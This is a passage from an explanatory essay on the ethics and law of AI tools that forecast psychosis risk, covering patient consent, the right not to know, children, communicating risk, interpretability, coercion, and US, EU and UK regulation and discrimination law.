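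Lane and Broome (2022), in *Towards personalised predictive psychiatry in clinical practice*, reply that models differ from a clinician's own estimate because their published accuracy often overstates how well they will do in a clinic, and because it is often impossible to see how they reached a result. This reply is good for some models but weak for the South London calculator, which uses five predictors with published weights.

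An AI forecast differs from a doctor's suspicion because the patient did not ask for it. A doctor's suspicion usually starts with something the patient said or did during an appointment about her health. A program searches everyone's notes for a disorder that nobody has mentioned and leaves a number in the record for other clinicians to find. Wershba compares this to a doctor who takes blood for routine tests and, without telling the patient, also has it tested for a BRCA1 mutation, which raises the risk of breast cancer. The patient would have reason to feel deceived even if the result was useful. A psychosis score differs in that it uses notes the doctor could already read, but the patient's surprise would be much the same.

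Opt-out with proper notice seems fair if a flag leads only to a few extra questions during an appointment, but opt-in is better if the flag leads to anything more. Scoring people without telling them is hard to justify while no trial has shown that the scores help anyone.

### What people say they want

Most people in the research on attitudes were imagining a tool that had never been used on them. Higson-Sweeney, Peycheva and Breedvelt (2026), in *‘It is just a prediction; it’s, like, not fact’*, interviewed 25 people aged 16 to 25 in the UK about tools that forecast depression and anxiety. They recruited participants mainly through social media and excluded anyone in acute distress. The video interviews averaged 22 minutes. Fourteen participants had experienced a mental health condition, and four said they had come across risk prediction tools before.

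Participants were open to the idea, but nearly all worried about privacy. They were happier for a tool to use medical records than data from their phones, although they tended to think phone data would give a more accurate picture. They also wanted preventive help to be opt-in, though some wondered whether this should apply to people at high risk. One participant objected to anyone having to accept help "just because an algorithm said you should". They wanted a health professional to confirm the score and talk them through the options.

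*No prediction without prevention*, a larger study of a depression tool for teenagers, reports on interviews and group discussions with 241 people in Brazil, Nepal, Nigeria and the UK. Only 23 were adolescents, and the rest were parents, teachers, health workers and others. Many participants wanted such a tool to be understandable and confidential, and to lead to preventive services for the teenagers it identified.

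Child psychiatrists seem more worried than the young people about discrimination. Neiders, Kalēja and Mileiko (2026) surveyed members of the European Society for Child and Adolescent Psychiatry online about tools for predicting severe mental disorders. Of the 81 respondents, 81.5% named earlier intervention as a main benefit, 92.6% were concerned about discrimination, and 74.1% about privacy. Members with strong views may have been more likely to respond, so the percentages are a rough guide to what European child psychiatrists think.

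None of these studies asked young people about psychosis, which people tend to find more frightening than anxiety. Higson-Sweeney and colleagues say researchers still need to study attitudes to tools for psychosis. Their participants also received no real score, and people often misjudge how they would feel about news they have not received.

### The right not to know

Some people would rather not know their risk. Neiders, Mežinska and van Haren (2025), in *Ethical and social issues in prediction of risk of severe mental illness*, reviewed 129 publications, most of them theoretical and many about genetic testing. Writers who defend a right not to know often argue that if nobody can treat or prevent a condition, the harm of knowing may outweigh the benefit. Some think the argument is stronger for mental illness than for cancer, because knowing the risk might help bring on the illness.

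Little direct evidence supports that last claim, and many people say they would want to know. In one survey in the review, 83% of psychiatric patients and 75% of their relatives said they would take a genetic test for mental illness. The figures fell to 38% and 30% if no treatment was available. Interest seems to depend heavily on whether people can act on the result, which is a reason for caution about psychosis forecasts. These respondents had a mental illness or a relative with one, though, and others may feel differently.

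The right not to know is hard to respect in practice, because a doctor can't offer the choice without giving something away. Suppose the girl's doctor asks only flagged patients, "Would you like to know your risk of psychosis?" In the Kaiser records, a diagnosis followed about 0.2% of all visits and 2.6% of flagged ones. If the girl knows how the system works, she can tell from the question that she is in the 2.6% group, even if she says no, and that is all she could have learned from the flag. If she doesn't know how it works, she may imagine something much worse.

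### Asking before there is a score

The obvious solution is to ask everyone in advance. If every patient gets the same question on joining a practice, being asked reveals nothing about any of them. The question could offer more choices than yes or no. Neiders and colleagues describe a proposal to ask people whether they want results that a doctor can act on, that could affect plans to have children, or that could affect other life plans. Fusar-Poli and colleagues recommend asking people whether they want their results and how much they want to hear.

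Asking in advance solves the problem of the question itself, but a girl who ticks a box at 15 may feel differently at 19, so the practice would have to ask again from time to time. People also have to guess how they would react to the news, and some of the CHR patients Woodberry and colleagues interviewed may have expected it to feel worse than it did.

The doctor's behaviour can also reveal the result. If the girl has chosen not to hear her score and the doctor starts asking whether she ever hears voices, she may guess why. The doctor could hide the reason by asking some unflagged patients the same questions. If the doctor asked one unflagged patient for every flagged one, a patient who got the questions could infer a risk of about 1.4% instead of 2.6%. If the doctor asked every young patient with anxiety, the questions would reveal nothing, but then the flag would hardly be needed.

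It is also difficult to keep a score secret. The girl may read her records, or another clinician may mention the score without knowing that she asked not to hear it. Someone who doesn't want to know their score is therefore usually better off not being scored, and the form should make that option easy to choose.

A patient's refusal should cover only forecasts. If a doctor thinks a patient who refused is already psychotic, the doctor should tell her and offer treatment, as with any other illness. The consent form needs to say so, or patients may think they have also turned down a diagnosis.

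Relatives make it even harder to protect a person's right not to know their risk. *Running in the FAMILY*, which describes a European research project on predicting mental illness in children whose parents have one, lists the child's right not to know among the ethical questions. If a mother learns that her family history and genes put her son at raised risk, he may find out from the way she treats him, even if he has filled in a form at his own doctor's saying he doesn't want to know.

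### Children and their parents

When a child is too young to give legal consent, a parent gives permission, and clinicians also ask the child for assent, meaning her own agreement as far as she can understand the decision. In the South London study, people under 16 needed both a parent's consent and their own assent to have the research interview. The researchers had to respect a refusal from any young person who could form an opinion, and anyone who turned 16 during the study had to give their own consent.

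These are good rules, but they applied only from the interview onwards. The program scored patients aged 14 and over, and the researchers could discuss a 14-year-old's flag with her clinician before she or her parents had heard of the study.

If a child refuses a forecast that her parents want, clinicians should generally respect her refusal. A forecast is rarely urgent, and a clinician who overrules her may lose her trust just when she needs to feel able to describe odd experiences. Her parents can suggest it again in a few months. If they think she is ill now, they can ask for an ordinary assessment, which doesn't require a forecast.

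The case is harder when a 15-year-old wants to talk about her risk and her parents refuse to allow it. A doctor can usually listen to her worries and ask about symptoms without involving a program. But weekly therapy is difficult to arrange without her parents, and the age at which she can consent to it alone depends on local law.

Parents may also want to know the result without telling the child. In an interview study that Neiders and colleagues describe, most participants with a personal or family history of mood disorders wanted their children tested before adolescence. Most of them also said they would keep the result to themselves until the child grew up or developed symptoms. That child would grow up not knowing why people treat her as at risk. She would also lose the chance to decide for herself later whether to be tested.

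For this reason, clinical geneticists advise against testing children for conditions that begin in adulthood unless treatment in childhood would help. This rule doesn't fit psychosis neatly, because psychosis often begins in the teens, and a girl who isn't tested until she is 18 could already be ill. The decision to test therefore depends mainly on whether early treatment would help, and so far treatment meets that condition more clearly for teenagers who are already psychotic than for those who are only at risk.

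*Presymptomatic Screening for Risks to Children's Mental Health* reports on six focus groups with 34 child mental health professionals in several European countries. The professionals thought that the benefits of screening had to outweigh its harms and that the results had to lead to something useful. They discussed the interests of children, parents and society without saying whose should come first.

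Being at risk doesn't make a young person unable to decide. Some people at CHR have intellectual disabilities or severe symptoms that affect their understanding, but most of the writers Neiders and colleagues cite on this point recommend judging each person individually. A clinician can ask the girl to explain in her own words what the score means and what would happen if she refused.

### How to explain a 10% risk

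A forecast is easier to understand as a number of people than as a percentage. Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies. Suppose an interview has put someone's risk of psychosis at 10% over the next year. Her clinician might say:

"Imagine 100 people whose answers were like yours. Over the next year, about 10 of them will have a first episode of psychosis and about 90 won't. I can't tell which group you'll be in. Psychosis means losing touch with what's real. It's different for everyone, and we can treat it. If all 100 had a course of talking therapy, our best guess is that 7 would become psychotic instead of 10. The number could be as low as 4, or therapy might make no difference. Therapy may also help with the worries you came in with. You don't have to decide today, and you can come back sooner if anything changes."

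The figures of 7 and 4 come from applying the 12-month results for CBT to a starting risk of 10%. The clinician mentions the 90 as well as the 10, refers to the same 100 people throughout, and says what period the forecast covers, because otherwise the patient might mistake 10% for her lifetime risk. Lane and Broome recommend making clear that a forecast is a probability, that people's experience of the same diagnosis varies, and that patients can often influence what happens. That last message needs some care with psychosis, since someone who does everything right and still becomes ill may blame herself.

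The 17-year-old's doctor should tell her that of 1,000 visits with a flag like hers, about 26 led to a diagnosis within a year and 974 did not. The doctor should use this observed rate rather than the model's estimate, which tends to be too low. The doctor also shouldn't call any such tool "80% accurate", because a flagged patient would naturally conclude that she had an 80% chance of psychosis.

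Labels such as "high risk" need numbers too. Higson-Sweeney and colleagues found that participants tended to think of scores as simply high or low. Some feared that a young person with a low score would dismiss real distress or avoid seeking help. If a service tells patients they weren't flagged for psychosis, it should add that this doesn't rule out the illness and that they should still ask for help if they notice symptoms.

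The order of the conversation also matters. Neiders and colleagues describe experiments in which people who received results showing a genetic susceptibility to depression tended to report more past symptoms. If a forecast of psychosis has a similar effect, a patient who hears her score before the interview may remember more odd experiences and seem to confirm it. A doctor could reduce this effect by asking about symptoms before explaining the score. But if the patient asks why the doctor wants to know, the doctor should answer honestly.

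Most of the young people in the UK study wanted a trained person to explain the result, and they disliked the idea of an email recommending therapy. *A Qualitative Exploration of Ethical Aspects of Using AI in Parkinson Disease* (Luckhaus, Scott Duncan and colleagues, 2026) reports similar views from a panel of 14 people with Parkinson's disease. They wanted professionals to deliver sensitive results but did not want those results to go only to doctors. One man wanted to see his own results first, with a careful analysis of what they meant. The panel also thought that forecasting who would develop the disease raised harder ethical questions than forecasting for people who already had it.

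Few clinicians are trained to tell people that they are at risk of a mental illness. Fusar-Poli and colleagues say researchers have hardly studied how best to do this, and call for guidelines and training. Genetic counselling offers a model, and one study in the Neiders review found that psychiatric genetic counselling left people feeling more in control. But genetic counsellors are scarce, and most studies of their work involve adults.

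### When the doctor can't explain the score

A doctor may know that a program has flagged the girl without knowing why. Lane and Broome argue that this undermines informed consent, because the doctor can't discuss the reasons for a recommendation. Doukas and colleagues go further and say that in psychiatry, interpretability should count for more than a small gain in accuracy. Psychiatrists have no blood test to check a strange result against, so they need to see how the model produced it.

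The opposing argument is that patients rarely need to know how a test works. Doctors prescribe antidepressants without fully understanding how they relieve depression, and patients can still give informed consent because they know how often the drugs help and what the side effects are. By the same reasoning, the girl needs to know how often flags like hers are right, what her doctor suggests, and what would happen if she did nothing. Her doctor can tell her all that without understanding the algorithm.

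This is convincing for an extra appointment or a few questions. It is less convincing if the score is used to justify something burdensome, because the girl then needs to be able to dispute it. Her notes might contain the word "psychosis" because her aunt has schizophrenia, or "voices" because she denied hearing any. Nobody can correct the score without knowing whether it depends on such words. A prediction with no explanation can be a good reason to look more closely at someone, but the case for treatment should rest on what the clinician finds.

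Doukas and colleagues warn that an explanation generated after a model has produced its score may give clinicians more confidence in the score than is warranted. A list of the words that most influenced a score, for example, does not show whether the score is right. Lane and Broome suggest that clinicians should at least know what data and variables a model uses, broadly how it produces a result, how it defines the outcome, and how reliable it is. They also prefer simple models where these work as well as complex ones, as they often have in forecasting psychosis.

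Clinicians may not put explanations first. In the survey of 81 child psychiatrists, 74.1% were concerned that AI algorithms could not be explained. But in *AI for mental health*, another survey of clinicians, respondents put more weight on prediction and monitoring than on being able to interpret the model. These results are compatible, since someone can worry about opaque models and still care more about whether the predictions are right.

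### Can anyone be made to act on a forecast?

A forecast of psychosis isn't enough to justify forcing anyone into treatment. Even with the best PRONIA model, only 44 of every 100 flagged people became psychotic. If a treatment cut the risk by a third, forcing it on those 100 people would prevent psychosis in about 15 of them and coerce the other 85 for no benefit.

The main objection to making decisions for people at risk is that they can usually decide for themselves, and better forecasts would not change that. Someone at clinical high risk of psychosis usually still has the insight that people often lose in psychosis. She may refuse therapy for bad reasons, but people with heart disease also refuse treatment for bad reasons. If she is likely to lose her judgement later, clinicians should ask her now what she wants. She could write down whom to call if she becomes ill, which treatments she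 would accept, and who should look after her affairs. This planning is one of the few useful things a forecast makes possible even if nothing can prevent the illness.

A forecast can be a reason to check on someone. If the check shows that she is psychotic and in danger, the law may allow compulsory treatment because of her condition at the time, not because of her score. The rules for minors differ between countries, and *Legislative differences in compulsory mental health care for children and adolescents* surveyed 35 experts in 24 of them. The difference between checking on someone and compelling treatment is clearest with suicide forecasts, because the danger is more immediate. About one in 19 veterans flagged by REACH VET attempted or died by suicide within 30 days. That risk is a very good reason to telephone everyone flagged, but a poor reason to detain them.

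The more realistic danger is that a score will sway a decision clinicians are already making. Lane and Broome give the example of a patient waiting to leave hospital. The staff may think she is ready, but a model puts her at high risk of a bad outcome. They may keep her in because they fear having to explain later why they ignored the warning. One safeguard would be to require staff to record a reason other than the score for keeping her, and to let her go home if they have none.

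Pressure can also come from outside medicine. A school might let a pupil return only if she sees a therapist, or an army might require recruits to accept a risk score. Refusing would look like having something to hide, so neither the pupil nor the recruit would have a real choice. Neiders and colleagues found that writers on the ethics of prediction have paid too little attention to mandatory use. Doukas and colleagues warn that a genetic forecast of someone's behaviour could lead to a harsher sentence in court and weaken the presumption of innocence.

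A doctor can still recommend something strongly. If an interview shows that the girl has distressing symptoms and is getting worse, her doctor should say plainly that she would benefit from help, and perhaps ask again a week later if she refuses. If the only evidence is a flag, the doctor should offer her another appointment and accept her answer.

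## What does current law require?

As of late 2026, device, AI and data protection laws in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom do not require anyone to show that patients do better when doctors act on a forecast of psychosis. Health services can usually score patients' records without asking them. A person with a high score but no symptoms has little protection if an employer turns her down because of the score.

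Suppose a company sells the program that flagged the 17-year-old. Device and AI rules determine whether the company may sell it, data protection rules determine how a health service may run it, and discrimination law limits what other people may do with the result.

### Selling the tool in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016 Congress exempted software that helps clinicians make decisions if it meets four criteria, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains.

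The software must not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace or a DNA sequence. It must use ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and discharge summaries, whose relevance is supported by "well-understood and accepted sources". It must advise a health professional without directing her, and she must be able to review the basis for the advice so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

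Until this year, forecasts failed the third test because the FDA's 2022 guidance counted a risk score for a specific disease as more than advice. The FDA has now deleted that statement, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. Software that gives a single recommendation still fails the test, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software passes the other tests.

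One of the FDA's examples is a program that predicts cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. A twelve-month forecast of psychosis from a patient's notes looks quite similar. The FDA would still regulate the cardiovascular program if it predicted events in the next 24 hours or used genetic variants of unproven relevance. The table applies this reasoning to some of the forecasting tools.

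| Tool | Likely position in the US | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| South London calculator | Probably no FDA review | It has five ordinary predictors with published weights |
| A model that scores words in notes, like Kaiser's | Depends on what the doctor can see | A flag with no explanation would fail the fourth test |
| PRONIA stepwise model | Regulated device | It uses MRI and genetic data |
| A model that analyses voice recordings | Regulated device | The FDA counts recorded speech as a signal |
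| Vanderbilt's suicide alerts | Unclear | Their 30-day forecast lies between the 24-hour forecasts the FDA regulates and a 90-day surgical forecast it leaves alone |

The fourth test is the hardest for the company selling the flag to pass. The FDA gives the example of a program, trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The program is a device because doctors can't tell what information it considered, whether its developers tested it on independent data, or which variables most influenced its advice. A program that displayed only "raised risk of psychosis" would fail the test for the same reasons.

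The company could fix this by listing the words that raised the score, describing the patients whose data it used to build the model, and publishing its test results. Some words would be hard to justify, such as the Danish model's "play" and "the game", which no accepted source links to schizophrenia.

The fourth test concerns disclosure and sets no minimum accuracy. A company could tell doctors that 37 in 38 flags are wrong and still pass. It would not need to compare patients whose doctors use the tool with patients whose doctors don't. The guidance isn't binding, and FDA Law Blog points out that the agency could later decide to enforce the rules.

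If the tool counted as a device, the company would have to give the FDA reasonable assurance that it was safe and effective. For a forecast, that would normally mean checking its flags against later diagnoses. The FDA now offers less advice on how to do this. According to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, the agency withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on 7 January 2026. Its decision-support guidance, reissued three weeks later, still refers developers to an international document with the same title as the withdrawn guidance.

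### Selling it in Europe and Britain

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 lists prediction and prognosis among the purposes that make a product a medical device, so the company could hardly argue that its forecasting software was not one. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa or higher. A notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to check devices, must assess the software before the company can sell it.

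The company would have to show that its inputs are associated with psychosis, that the program calculates scores correctly, and that the scores are accurate for the intended patients. It would not normally need a randomised trial, which the regulation requires mainly for implants and the highest-risk devices. European approval would be good evidence that the flags had passed some validation, but would not show that acting on them helps.

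A hospital that builds its own tool can use it without review by a notified body if nothing equivalent is on the market and the hospital doesn't pass the tool to other organisations. This exemption might cover a model like the Danish one, which researchers built from the records of the service that would use it.

Britain's medical device rules date from 2002 and come from older European directives, whose definition of a device mentions diagnosis, prevention and monitoring but not prediction. Under those rules, companies can certify much medical software themselves. The British regulator has long planned to put such software in higher risk classes. Until it does, a tool that can be sold in Britain without an outside assessment could need one in Ireland.

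### The EU's AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, a medical device that uses AI is high-risk if a notified body has to assess it. The law firm Taylor Wessing says this applies to the vast majority of such devices. The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation and logs, allow for human oversight, and monitor the system after sale.

These duties come closer than any other current law to addressing the validation problems of psychosis models. The data must represent the clinic's patients and setting, so a company that had used only Californian records would have to explain why its model suited patients in Portugal. The company must also declare its system's accuracy, but the Act sets no minimum and doesn't require evidence that patients benefit.

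None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them until 2 August 2028, partly because technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service keeps up to date, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management, had come out by October 2026.

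The postponement also gives companies a reason to sell early. If a system is on the market before the deadline, the company can keep selling it without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The 2024 Act set a final compliance date of August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities, which may include public hospitals. A psychosis model needs recalibrating when it moves to a new clinic or the patients change. If recalibration counted as a significant change, the company would have a financial reason to leave the model's probabilities wrong.

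The EU may also reduce these duties before they take effect. The European Commission must specify by August 2027 which duties it will limit for products where other law gives equal protection. Taylor Wessing describes a further proposal, from December 2025, to make the device rules the main law for medical devices and apply the AI Act to them only to a limited extent.

The 2026 regulation makes it easier to check whether a model is worse for some groups. Developers and hospitals may use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, if other data would not work and they delete the sensitive data afterwards. Hospitals are not required to do this. The best documented bias in psychosis models is against people with less education, and hospitals would not need special permission to check for it because the law doesn't treat schooling as sensitive data.

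The AI Act does little about consent. Organisations that use certain high-risk systems to make or support decisions about people must tell those people. This duty covers listed uses such as recruitment and life insurance, but not medical devices in general. From December 2027, a life insurer that used a psychosis score to set premiums would have to tell the customer, but a clinic using the same score would have no such duty under the Act.

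### Scoring patients without asking them

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, information about a person's risk of disease is health data. A patient's risk score therefore has the same protection as a diagnosis. A health service can use health data with the patient's explicit consent, but it can also rely on another legal basis, such as preventive medicine or medical diagnosis. It must tell patients what it does with their data, usually in a privacy notice, which few patients read.

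Under EU law, patients of a public health service can often object to having their risk of mental illness scored, and the service must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. British law is similar. In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA lets clinics use records for treatment and for running their services without patients' permission, and it gives patients no general right to refuse a score.

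### Does it matter if a doctor makes the decision?

Article 22 of the GDPR limits decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. If such a decision uses health data, the organisation needs either the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

This rule probably still applies when a clinician merely passes on the tool's alert. European regulators expect meaningful human involvement, meaning that someone with the authority and competence to change the decision actually considers it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score calculated by the German company SCHUFA can itself be the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to lend. By the same reasoning, if a clinic refers every flagged patient, the alert is the automated decision, even if a doctor signs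 each referral.

The South London study stayed within this limit for the patients it flagged, since clinicians turned down nearly half of the possible referrals. The unflagged patients are a harder case because nobody looked at their scores, and some of them soon became psychotic. If leaving someone without an assessment counts as a significant decision, that decision was fully automated. A court might find that these patients lost nothing, because they received the care they would have had without the program.

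The UK has loosened its version of the rule on automated decisions. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026, and that these decisions, once generally banned with some exceptions, are now generally allowed with safeguards. People affected by an automated decision must be able to learn about it, comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. The law firm Wiggin notes that strict limits remain for sensitive data, which includes health data.

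The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the British rules, published draft guidance in March 2026. According to the law firm blog Inside Privacy, the ICO recognises in the draft that the same decision can be significant for some people and trivial for others. In that case, it encourages organisations to protect everyone unless they can accurately tell the two groups apart. A clinic can't do this for unflagged patients, because it doesn't know which of them will become ill. The draft therefore gives some support to extending the safeguards to everyone the program scores.

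In an impact assessment of its draft, the British regulator, the ICO (2026), also reports evidence that organisations apply human involvement inconsistently. Even if they applied it well, a doctor could consider a flag carefully and still refer the girl without anyone having asked whether she wanted to be scored.

### Must a hospital act on a score?

Holding a forecast might create a duty to respond to it. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a hospital that knows, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to a patient's life may have to take reasonable steps to protect that patient. In *Rabone v Pennine Care* (2012), the UK Supreme Court applied this duty to a 24-year-old voluntary patient who killed herself on home leave. Expert evidence put her risk at about 5% on the day she left and 20% two days later, and the court held that the risk was real and immediate.

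A suicide flag like REACH VET's is much weaker evidence, because only about one in 1,800 flagged veterans dies by suicide within 30 days. A psychosis flag is weaker still, because it forecasts an illness and doesn't directly predict danger to life. It also isn't grounds for detention in England, where the Mental Health Act requires that the person has a disorder now and that there is a need to protect her or someone else.

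### Discrimination against someone who is not ill

The Americans with Disabilities Act covers people who have a physical or mental impairment that substantially limits them, have a record of one, or lose a job because an employer believes they have an impairment. An employer who turns down the girl because she might become psychotic may not believe she has an impairment now.

In 2019, two federal appeals courts considered whether the Americans with Disabilities Act protects people from discrimination based on an employer's fear that they will develop an impairment. In *Shell v. BNSF*, a railway refused to hire a man because his obesity might lead to sleep apnoea, diabetes or heart disease. In *EEOC v. STME*, a massage business dismissed a woman because she might catch Ebola on a trip to Ghana. Both courts held that the Act does not provide this protection.

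The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) of 2008 does protect people who are healthy now. It bars health insurers and most employers from using genetic information, which includes genetic tests and family medical history. The table shows how the two laws might apply to a job applicant.

| Applicant | Disabilities Act | GINA |
|---|---|---|
| Has a flag based on her notes, with no family history in them | Probably not protected | Not protected |
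| Has a high genetic risk score for schizophrenia | Probably not protected | Protected |
| Has a score that includes a parent's psychosis | Probably not protected | Arguably protected |
| Has distressing mild psychotic symptoms that a clinic is treating | Probably protected | Protected only for family history or genetic tests |
| Has a diagnosed psychotic disorder | Usually protected | Not protected for the diagnosis itself |

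The third row is uncertain because a score can be partly based on family history without revealing it. The NAPLS-2 calculator uses psychosis in close relatives as an input, but this hardly changes the result, so an employer who saw only "24%" would learn almost nothing about the applicant's family. However, GINA also restricts asking for genetic information, and a company that required applicants to complete the calculator would be asking them about their relatives.

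The girl may have more legal protection for her anxiety than for a psychosis she has not developed. Anxiety disorders count as impairments, so an employer who rejected her for one could face a claim. Employers cannot ask medical questions before making a job offer. After the offer, they can require a medical examination if they require it of everyone starting the same kind of job, and this is probably when an employer would learn of an old flag.

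In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 also defines disability by an impairment's effects, but the courts have been more willing to consider effects that an employer expects in the future. In *Chief Constable of Norfolk v Coffey* (2019), a police force rejected an officer with slight hearing loss because it thought she might later be unfit for front-line work. The Court of Appeal upheld her disability discrimination claim. She already had a condition that the force expected to get worse, so the ruling would help someone with mild psychotic symptoms more than someone whom an AI has flagged but who has no symptoms.

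EU employment law protects people with long-term limitations, and a risk score alone doesn't cause any. Some countries go further. Since 1996, Denmark has had restrictions on employers collecting health information to learn an employee's risk of future illness. That kind of rule would cover a psychosis risk score whatever data went into it, and no one would have to decide whether a person at risk is disabled.

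### Forecasts outside medicine

Under the Affordable Care Act of 2010, American health insurers can't refuse people or charge them more because of their medical history. Neither that law nor GINA covers life, disability or long-term care insurance, so a life insurer that obtained the girl's records could generally take the flag into account, subject to state law. British insurers have agreed with the government not to use predictive genetic test results in most cases, but the agreement doesn't cover scores a program calculates from ordinary medical notes.

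An app that gives a forecast directly to its user doesn't qualify for the US exemption for clinicians' software. The FDA counts software that advises patients as a device, although it doesn't enforce device requirements for many low-risk wellness products. In both the US and the EU, the rules that apply depend heavily on what the company claims. A company whose app tells a user she has a 20% chance of psychosis must comply with device law, but it may not have to if the app instead tells her that her sleep and mood look "out of balance", even if the same model produced both messages.

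Data protection law is harder to avoid in Europe. Any app that estimates a user's risk of psychosis processes health data and will generally need her explicit consent. In Britain, a 13-year-old can consent to an app's use of her data without her parents, whereas the South London researchers needed a parent's agreement to interview anyone under 16.

HIPAA doesn't cover most apps. The main federal protection against misuse of the data they collect comes from the Federal Trade Commission, which in 2023 made the online therapy company BetterHelp pay $7.8 million over claims that it had shared users' health information with advertisers. Washington State's health data law goes further. It covers conclusions about someone's health that an algorithm draws from other kinds of information, and it requires companies to get consent for most uses beyond the service a person asked for.

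A school can't rely on the exemption for clinicians' software if the program advises teachers, because they are not licensed health professionals. American schools that use federal education money for a survey generally need parents' consent before requiring pupils to answer questions about mental or psychological problems. That rule doesn't cover a program that analyses essays or attendance records the school already has. The EU bans schools and employers from using AI to infer emotions from people's faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. A school could try to justify a mental health forecast under that exception, and the ban doesn't cover written work.

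A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to crisis services. The law concerns what users express now, so it would not require a company to tell a user that it had estimated her future risk of psychosis from months of conversation. In the EU, she could ask for a copy of the estimate under the GDPR, but she would first have to suspect that it existed.
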